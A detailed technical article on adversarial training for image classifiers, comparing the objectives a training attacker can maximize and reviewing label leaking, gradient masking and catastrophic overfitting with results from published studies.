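# Which objective the attacker should maximize in adversarial training

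## What a training adversary maximizes, and why the choice is open

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack slightly alters each input to make the model fail on it. The model then learns from this altered input, called an adversarial example, together with the correct label. The method exists because neural networks that do very well on ordinary photographs can fail badly after tiny, deliberate changes to them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the famous case in which an image network labels a panda a gibbon, with high confidence, after the attack adds a faint pattern of noise.

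Adversarial training has outlasted many other defences. Wiyatno and colleagues mention a group of defences that one conference accepted in 2018 and that other researchers circumvented shortly after the acceptance decisions. *S2O* (2026), a paper on the statistics of a network's weights, still ranks adversarial training among the most effective defences.

The training adversary is the attack run inside the training loop, as distinct from the attack that testers later run on the finished model. It is a search procedure, so it needs a quantity to maximize. Its purpose is to make the model wrong, but no one can maximize that directly. It has to maximize a substitute, and different substitutes lead to different attacks.

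### The min-max problem

Most work on the subject starts from the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out. Take an input x with true label y, a model with weights θ, a set S of allowed perturbations δ, and a loss L that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Training then means solving

min over θ of the average, over the data, of { max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

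For each training input, the inner maximization searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. The formulation is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss guarantees that no attack within S can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet, since the loss at every other allowed perturbation is no higher.

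The set S must contain only changes that leave the picture's meaning unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual benchmark lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Papers call such a limit ε and write this one as 8/255. It is about 3% of the range, which a person hardly notices.

The formula uses the letter L for both the inner loss, which the attacker maximizes, and the outer loss, which training then minimizes over the weights. In code these are separate lines, so a designer can change one without changing the other.

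### Logits, losses and the search

A classifier with K classes gives each class a raw score, its logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true class y. It is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0.

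The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, with no conversion to probabilities. Ignoring ties, it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input.

Finding the true maximum over S is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Everyone approximates. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from a random perturbation inside the limit and repeats one update:

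δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the inner loss with respect to δ), −ε, +ε )

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same small step α. Clipping then returns any value that exceeds the limit to that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the limit.

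Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation.

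### Why the attacker needs a substitute

As a function of the perturbation, misclassification equals 0 where the model is right and 1 where it is wrong, with a jump at the boundary. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search cannot use it to find the direction of the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, faced this choice when they built attacks aimed at a chosen class. They listed seven smooth functions that could replace the condition "the model now predicts the target". Some use probabilities and others use logits, including a version of the logit margin. All seven are meant to agree on where success begins, but their slopes differ before that point, and a gradient search uses only the slope to choose its steps.

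The defender has a good reason to train by minimizing cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is at least log 2 whenever the model errs, so dividing it by log 2 gives an upper bound on the error rate, and minimizing cross-entropy lowers that bound. The attacker doesn't have the same reason to maximize cross-entropy, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error rate. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) used this asymmetry in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to prove that the attacker and defender need different objectives.

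An example with three classes is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first class is the true one and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, A and B.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, −3.0 |
| Probabilities | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.52, 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Margin loss | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Predicted class | first (correct) | second (wrong) |

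An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy picks A, which the model still classifies correctly, while one that maximizes the margin loss picks B, which the model misclassifies. A better search would not change the first attacker's choice, because A has the highest cross-entropy.

This happens because cross-entropy, which can be written as log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y)) with the sum over the wrong classes, depends on every wrong class, while the margin loss depends only on the strongest one. In A, two wrong classes come close to the true class without passing it, and together they take more probability from it than the one wrong class that passes it in B. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so cross-entropy always increases with the margin loss and the conflict cannot arise. With K classes, a correctly classified input can have a cross-entropy up to log K, while a misclassified one can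 have a cross-entropy as low as log 2. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a cross-entropy between about 0.69 and 2.30 therefore doesn't show by itself whether the attack has succeeded.

The band widens as the number of classes grows. In a similar example from Robey and colleagues, adding classes makes the cross-entropy of the harmless perturbation grow without bound, while that of the harmful one stays fixed. These outputs are hand-picked, whereas a real attacker chooses a perturbation of the input, not a row of logits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) partly addresses this limitation with an explicit function of a two-dimensional perturbation. Maximizing cross-entropy exactly leads to the point (0, 0.8), where the prediction is still correct, while maximizing the margin leads to a point of the same length where it is wrong. This function is also constructed, so how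 often trained networks behave this way remains an empirical question.

### Danskin's theorem

So far the margin looks like the better objective. But the outer minimization gives an argument for having the attacker maximize the same loss that the model minimizes.

Updating the weights requires the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the worst-case perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, removes this difficulty under certain conditions. Informally, if δ* is the only perturbation that attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient of the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. One can therefore find the worst perturbation and train on x + δ* as if it were a normal input. A small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Adversarial training follows this procedure in practice,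 and Mądry and colleagues offered the theorem as its justification.

Mądry and colleagues added a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, even when there are several maximizers. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Mathematics of Data* (2023), give a counterexample in which the model is a single number w, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is w·δ. The worst-case loss is then |w|, which is lowest at w = 0, where every δ is a maximizer. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, so the update lowers w and |w| rises. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

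This gap seems to do little harm. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several maximizers into a true descent direction. With it, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. Yet ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (two common building blocks of image classifiers), a result they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher likewise notes in slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

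A more ordinary worry is that the search is inexact. PGD with seven or ten steps finds a good perturbation but seldom the best one, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can make the weight update misleading. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, but notes that training works anyway. Mądry and colleagues gave a better reply by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, so a single run probably comes close to the best value that gradient methods can reach. However, the loss they recorded was cross-entropy, and as the three-class example shows, similar cross-entropy at two endpoints does not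 mean that the model is equally right or wrong at both.

The last condition, that the perturbation maximizes the *outer* loss, bears most directly on the choice of objective. If the weights minimize cross-entropy while the attacker maximizes the margin, the attacker returns B. The update lowers the cross-entropy at B, but the worst-case cross-entropy, which is at A, is not guaranteed to fall. If the attacker maximizes cross-entropy instead, the theorem's condition is met (setting aside uniqueness and exactness), but the model trains on A, which it already classified correctly, and the update may or may not correct the error at B as a side effect. There is an argument for matching the two losses if the goal is to lower the worst-case value of a particular loss, and for separating them if the goal is to remove errors.

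### Gradient masking

Experiments should settle which objective is best, but testing the trained models with gradient attacks can mislead. In gradient masking, a model's gradients stop guiding attacks to the errors it still makes within the allowed perturbation limit. The attacks miss these errors, so the model looks more robust than it is.

Masking can arise from overconfidence alone. If the true class leads by a large enough number of logit points, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the others to 0. Cross-entropy and its gradient are then both zero, so PGD stays where it started. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) therefore recommends objectives that operate on the logits, which vary roughly linearly with the input, while the loss can vary exponentially.

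Adversarial training can also produce masking by itself. The outer minimization lowers the loss at whatever points the training adversary returns. Weights can achieve this by leaving no harmful perturbation within the limit, or by bending the loss surface so that this adversary no longer finds the harmful ones. From inside the training loop the two outcomes look identical. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described the second outcome as a degenerate minimum of one-step training, in which the model has made the attack worse instead of becoming robust. The numbers can be stark. A wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. (Its clean accuracy was only 90.3%, a symptom of label leaking, in which the perturbation itself betrays the true label.)

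That network would have looked highly robust if tested with FGSM alone. A weak test misses the same adversarial examples as a weak training adversary, particularly when both maximize the same objective, so the test result hides the weakness of both. Gowal and colleagues found a milder case of this when comparing cross-entropy with margin loss. They trained the same architecture with each as the inner loss, kept cross-entropy as the outer loss, and tested both models twice. The weaker test was 40-step PGD on the margin loss. The stronger one combined several attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, which became the standard test of robust accuracy after its publication in 2020.

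| Inner loss | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |

The margin-trained model scores almost a point higher than the cross-entropy model on the weaker test but two points lower on the stronger one. Ten repeat trainings of the cross-entropy model varied by only 0.23 points, so the second gap is unlikely to be chance. The margin-trained model had learned to withstand the kind of margin attack used in training. This shows that an objective that is better aimed in theory can give a worse training adversary once PGD has to maximize it and the network has thousands of updates in which to adapt. It does not refute the three-class example, which concerns where an exact maximum lies.

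### What the designer can vary

The first decision is which function to maximize, and there are options besides cross-entropy and the margin. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora reflect a standard loss about the origin, which turns it from an upper bound on the error into a lower bound. They can then prove that the attack converges for two-layer networks. An attack can also combine objectives. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems devise machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial trainer written by an agent running on GPT-5.4, whose attack maximizes cross-entropy plus a margin term. This is hardly evidence that the combination is right, but it suggests that the field has not settled on an objective.

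The designer also decides whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack pushes the input away from the true class and accepts any error, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen wrong class. That class can be chosen at random, by the model's current ranking, or by trying them all. Maximizing the margin exactly requires trying them all, because the wrong class that scores highest at the start of a search may not be the easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

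The attacker also doesn't need to know the true label. It can instead maximize the difference between the model's predictions on the altered and clean inputs, commonly measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The attacker then searches for instability in the model's output, whether or not the clean prediction was correct.

In all of these attacks, a person writes the objective as a formula and PGD or a similar method maximizes it. The alternative is a learned attacker, a second neural network that trains alongside the classifier and either outputs the perturbations or decides how the attack makes them. Someone still has to choose that network's training objective.

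## 2014 to 2017: one-step attacks and label leaking

The earliest attacks on neural networks were too slow for a training loop, because each adversarial example required a costly constrained optimization. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that search with the single gradient calculation of FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign( gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x )

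L is normally the cross-entropy that the model trains on, so the attacker maximizes the same function that the model minimizes.

FGSM finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear in the input. The best change within the limit then moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A linear model also shows why such small changes do damage. If an input has n values and the model's weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

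Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. They then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss, recomputing the attacks at every update, and the error fell to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation.

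FGSM images computed on the undefended network produced 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from images computed with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker with access to the model's own gradients ought to do better than one who uses another model's, and this reversal looks more important now than it did in 2014.

### Five objectives for one step

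Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on batches of 16 clean and 16 attacked images. They drew the perturbation size for each attacked image at random, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size.

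They also varied the objective of the single step:

- **True label.** This is FGSM, which increases the loss on y.
- **Predicted label.** The formula is the same, with the model's own prediction in place of y.
- **Least likely class.** The attack finds the class with the lowest predicted probability and decreases the loss on that class: x_adv = x − ε · sign( gradient of L(θ, x, y_LL) ).
- **Random class.** The attack takes the same targeted step towards a class drawn at random.
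- **Entropy.** The attack increases the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which makes the model less certain without favouring any class.

Their main finding came from two models, each trained and tested with the same attack. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (true label) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
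| Least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The FGSM-trained model scored 12 points higher on images attacked with a perturbation of size 8 than on clean ones. The model trained on least-likely-class attacks scored about 4 points lower on the attacked images, as expected of a model that resists an attack fairly well.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. They defined an image's label as leaked if the model classifies the image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but misclassifies it after an attack that does not. If enough labels leak, the model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

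They then re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found label leaking there too. At the worst perturbation size, 0.3, the network leaked 79 labels among the 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than the leak removed, so accuracy still fell under attack and nobody had noticed the leak.

A second experiment compared the objectives as training attacks, after a shorter run of 90,000 updates.

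| Training attack | Test attack | Clean | Size 2 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| True label (FGSM) | FGSM | 74.9 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Predicted label | FGSM | 76.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Entropy | FGSM | 76.4 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Random class | FGSM | 76.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Least likely class | FGSM | 76.3 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
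| True label, gradient scaled to unit length | Least likely class | 76.8 | 44.0 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| True label, gradient scaled by its largest entry | Least likely class | 75.6 | 52.2 | 30.9 | 25.0 |
| Random signs | FGSM | 76.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 32.7 |

The numbers do not form a single ranking because the rows were not all tested with the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues used the least-likely-class attack for the two rows with scaled gradients and FGSM for the rest. They warned that label leaking makes the FGSM row artificially high and recommended training with the random or least likely class.

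Label leaking may have inflated the accuracies in those two rows as well. The random-class model scored 76.5% on FGSM images of size 8 and 76.4% on clean ones, so the attack did not reduce its accuracy. Its accuracy also rose between sizes 2 and 8, although a larger perturbation should lower it. Kurakin and colleagues saw accuracy rise with size in another test of a least-likely-class model, and they attributed that to label leaking. Although the training perturbations were computed without the true label, the FGSM test perturbations were computed from it.

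The predicted-label row is harder to explain. When the model classifies an image correctly, as it does for about three quarters of the test images, the predicted label is the true label and the attack is identical to FGSM. Yet training on the two attacks gave results 44 points apart, and predicted-label training left the model hardly better off than no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues offer no explanation, but the result shows that removing the true label is not enough to make a good training attack.

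### How a perturbation can reveal the label

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the model's score be w·x + b, and let it predict the sign of that score. Its cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The gradient of this loss with respect to x is −y·w times a positive number, so FGSM adds

δ = −ε · y · sign(w)

The formula no longer depends on the image x, so every image of the first class receives the pattern −ε·sign(w), and every image of the second class receives its negative. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this attack to a linear model that separates threes from sevens, and it raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

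A linear model cannot benefit from the pattern, because the attack always lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so adding the pattern turns some background pixels grey, and the label alone determines which ones. A more flexible model that learns to distinguish the two grey patterns can classify the image without using the digit, and its training loss on attacked images will fall as it would if the model had become robust.

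In the two-class model, the least-likely-class attack targets the class the model did not predict. It adds the same pattern as FGSM when the model classifies the clean image correctly and the opposite pattern when it doesn't. The pattern therefore indicates the model's prediction and adds no information about the true label beyond what is in the clean image, so detecting it cannot raise accuracy above the clean level.

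In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, and there are many more than two patterns. Kurakin and colleagues believed that one-step perturbations were still simple and predictable enough for a network to recognize. Their evidence is that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it used the label but took many small steps. They presumed that many steps produce more varied perturbations. They did not isolate a pattern or show a network detecting one, so their explanation is a reasonable inference from these comparisons.

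Label leaking affected testing as well as training, so Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM, or any other attack defined by the true label, to measure robustness. Later work cited label leaking as a reason to train with attacks that ignore the label, such as feature scattering in 2019.

### The dispute over the cause

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found label leaking in a network trained without any perturbations made with the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using the least-likely-class attack and tested it with FGSM. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images, 86.0% of images with FGSM perturbations of size 2, and 95.2% of images with FGSM perturbations of size 16. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

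Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. FGSM's single large step works only if the direction of the gradient at the clean image still raises the loss further along. To check this, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and at the attacked image. In smaller networks trained with one-step attacks, the correlation fell faster along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. For perturbation sizes between about 1 and 3 it became slightly negative, which means that a further step in the original direction lowers the loss. They also found that gradients at images attacked toward the least likely class closely resembled gradients at FGSM images, which would explain why training on one attack affects the other.

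This evidence rules out the simplest version of the earlier account, in which a network must train on true-label perturbations before it can exploit them. But the true label still matters, because Na and colleagues' FGSM test used it. To score above its clean accuracy, a network must correct some images that it gets wrong when they are clean, and the information it needs to do so comes from the perturbation, which was computed from the true label. The bent loss surface describes how the network comes to respond to that information, so the two explanations are compatible. The negative correlation is small, an average over 128 images with a wide spread, and Na and colleagues call it only a possible reason.

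Others accepted that labels leak and trained with FGSM anyway. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, argued that training needs the strongest attack available. They compared FGSM with the least-likely-class and random-class attacks on CIFAR-100 networks. They computed the attacks on copies of each network saved throughout its training and tested them on the finished network. FGSM caused the largest drop in accuracy over a wide range of perturbation sizes, whether the network was trained normally or on any of the three attacks. They saw the same trend on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

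The result for the normally trained network is fair evidence that FGSM is the better one-step attack, since that network had no chance to adapt to it. The result is also plausible, because FGSM succeeds with any wrong class, while the least-likely-class attack aims for the class that is usually hardest to reach. But Kurakin and colleagues were worried about what happens to the attack once a network trains on it, and a test on a fixed network doesn't show that.

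Vivek and colleagues observed part of that problem. Their FGSM-trained networks withstood attacks computed on copies saved late in training but failed against attacks computed on early copies, and they concluded that training had weakened the attacks computed on the networks. They then added attacks from saved copies to the training, which raised the worst accuracy over all copies on CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to 79.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255. However, every test in the comparison used a one-step attack, and 79.3% is suspiciously high. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in Robey and colleagues' comparison, a much larger one from 2023, keeps 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

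### Stopping the leak did not make models robust

The model that Kurakin and colleagues trained on the least-likely-class attack showed no visible label leaking on that attack and scored above 70% at every perturbation size. They then tested a model trained this way against the iterative version of the attack, which takes many steps of size 1 towards the least likely class.

| Test attack and model | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
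|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, least likely class: adversarially trained | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Iterative, least likely class: undefended | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, true label: adversarially trained | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Iterative, true label: undefended | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

At size 16, the trained model classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for a model with no adversarial training. Under the iterative true-label attack, it did slightly worse than the undefended model. Changing the objective had removed the visible symptom of the problem but had not made the model usefully more resistant to attacks that search better.

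The table also compares objectives for iterative attacks, which take many steps. Against the undefended model at size 16, maximizing the loss on the true label left 25.9% of images correctly classified, while aiming at the least likely class left 0.7%. The least likely class was therefore a very effective target over many steps, even though it is the hardest to reach in one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and did not improve robustness. Training on iterative attacks that aim at a chosen class came later.

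Tramèr and colleagues found evidence in the same kind of model for the degenerate minimum, where a network weakens the training attack instead of becoming robust. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, they examined Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3, which was trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack, and compared the loss from that attack with the loss from an iterative attack. On average, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients pointed in less useful directions, although their average size was larger, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

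Tramèr and colleagues exposed the damage with a simple modification to the one-step attack. They used half of the perturbation limit on a random step, then measured the gradient and used the other half to follow it. This raised the error from 69.6% to 80.0% on the ordinary network and from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained one. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3% on the adversarially trained network, so a random first step worked better there than following the gradient at the clean image.

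They also tested whether the perturbations themselves had become weaker or the network had merely memorized how to resist one kind. To do this, they moved the attacks to a different, undefended network. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error there, while those computed on the adversarially trained version caused only 31.1%, which showed that the perturbations had become weaker in general.

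This happened in a model whose training attack never used the true label, so label leaking cannot be the root cause of the failure. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* addresses the failure by taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network cannot influence. This reduced the worst error from 40.8% to 33.4% under attacks transferred from unseen networks, but iterative attacks on the model itself still succeeded about as often as before.

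Adding a random first step did not make one-step training robust to multi-step attacks either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on the modified attack, and its accuracy was over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues examined networks after training. Later researchers tracked networks during one-step training and found that the failure can be sudden. The network gains real robustness against PGD for a while, then loses nearly all of it within a few updates. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker training attack rather than to the training data. In its experiments, accuracy under FGSM jumped around the thirteenth pass through the data while accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped. FGSM accuracy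 jumped on test images as well as training images, so the network had not simply memorized its training set.

The FGSM row of Robey and colleagues' results shows the outcome for a CIFAR-10 network and perturbations of 8/255. APGD, in the last line, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Test attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 81.96% | 75.43% |
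| FGSM | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| 10-step PGD | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| 40-step PGD | 42.66% | 1.62% |
| APGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

At the last checkpoint, the network's accuracy was nearly 19 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, which is characteristic of label leaking. Its accuracy under PGD was close to zero.

More steps prevent the collapse. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, with FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 7-step PGD fell to almost zero after 19 passes through the data, while training on multi-step examples avoided this. Changing the objective alone does not seem to be enough. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also reports the collapse with one step of DeepFool in place of FGSM. DeepFool moves toward the nearest decision boundary instead of maximizing cross-entropy.

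Label leaking resembles catastrophic overfitting, but the two may not be the same phenomenon. Both can put FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy while iterative attacks succeed, and some explanations of catastrophic overfitting resemble Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) attributes catastrophic overfitting to spurious functions that fit FGSM images and behave unpredictably everywhere else. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues triggered it deliberately by modifying natural images to include easy features that distinguish the classes. They found that these features induced a learning shortcut that led to catastrophic overfitting. A perturbation that reveals the label would be such a feature. But in their experiment the feature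 was part of the data, so the result supports the analogy without showing that leaked labels cause catastrophic overfitting in ordinary FGSM training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a more recent counterpart to Na and colleagues' bent loss surface. It identifies "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images on which the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few appear before catastrophic overfitting, while the network still looks healthy. Penalizing them prevented it with little extra computation, which suggests that they contribute to it. They are also plausibly linked to label leaking, since an attack that turns a wrong prediction into a right one usually lowers the loss on that image.

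Label leaking and the loss of robustness are still worth distinguishing, because only leaking depends on the test attack using the true label. Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class model lost robustness without leaking. Its accuracy was 72.0% under its own one-step attack, which is below its clean accuracy, and 1.5% under the iterative version. Robey and colleagues' best checkpoint seems to show the reverse, leaking while staying fairly robust, with 94.26% under FGSM, well above its clean accuracy, and 42.64% under PGD. This combination is odd, because FGSM accuracy normally jumps when PGD accuracy collapses, so the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. The evidence fits best with a common cause, which is that one-step training distorts the loss surface around the data. Whether accuracy under attack then rises above clean accuracy depends on whether the test perturbation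 carries information about the label.

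## 2017 to 2019: aiming the attack at a chosen wrong class

The untargeted PGD attack on cross-entropy that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017 became the default training adversary. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand the others too. Their MNIST network seemed to support this, keeping 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of the untargeted attack and 92.7% against 40 steps of a targeted version. The choice of target mattered more on ImageNet, where the two kinds of attack gave very different results.

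### Why aim at a class

The original reason for choosing a target class was to cause more interesting errors. ImageNet has many classes that even people confuse, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model predict a similar class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls mistaking one breed of sled dog for another uninteresting, and introduces the iterative least-likely-class attack to cause more striking errors, such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

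Most errors fall in classes similar to the true one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examines 21,651 adversarial examples made from pictures of domesticated animals, a group of 123 classes out of 1,000. The models put 83.5% of them in another class in the same group. A wrong class chosen at random would be in that group about 12% of the time.

The other reason is label leaking. A targeted attack computes its perturbation from the image, the model and the target, so the true label can affect the perturbation only through the choice of target. With K equally frequent classes, the full label carries log₂ K bits. If the designer draws the target at random from the wrong classes and a network recovers it perfectly from the perturbation, the network can rule out one class. That leaves K − 1 equally likely classes, so the network has gained log₂ K − log₂(K − 1) = log₂(K/(K −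 1)) bits about the label.

| Classes | Full label | Random wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.0014 bits |

The figure for the random target is an upper limit, because a real network also receives the image. If the image leaves two of ten classes equally plausible, the target reveals the correct class only when it is the incorrect one of those two. This happens one time in nine, so the target provides 0.11 bits of information on average.

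Choosing a target gains nothing when there are only two classes. The only possible target is the other class, and raising its probability is the same as lowering that of the true class. The gradients of the targeted and untargeted objectives therefore have the same signs, so the two attacks take identical steps, and the target fully reveals the true label.

### Random, least likely or most confusing

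A designer can also pick the target from the model's ranking of the classes. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) proposed the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. This is the model's second-ranked class if it classifies the clean image correctly and its top-ranked class otherwise, so the target reveals whether the model was right. For a network that is right 90% of the time, this provides up to 0.47 bits of information per image on average, three times as much as a random target on CIFAR-10. The least likely wrong class reveals almost nothing, since a trained network seldom ranks the true class last.

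Wang and Zhang found that the least likely class was not the safest target, although it would be if safety depended only on the amount of leaked information. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks with a limit of 8/255, some with a random start like PGD's and some without. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and both tests use untargeted attacks.

| Training attack | Random start | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
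|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8 | 55.8 | 48.0 |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6 | 97.9 | 0.0 |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4 | 46.6 | 36.0 |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4 | 70.7 | 40.3 |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9 | 62.6 | 48.4 |

Without a random start, training with attacks aimed at the least likely class failed as completely as FGSM training. Only training with attacks aimed at the most confusing class gave the network any robustness to PGD.

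Wang and Zhang attribute this to the strength of the attacks. The network trained on FGSM with a random start classified 55.4% of images correctly after a single step towards the most confusing class, about the same as after FGSM (55.8%), but 75.5% after a single step towards the least likely class. They suggest that a slight change can seldom make an image look like something very different. Kurakin and colleagues had found that targeting the least likely class over many steps was very effective, but the network they attacked was undefended, and an attack can make such a network predict almost any class.

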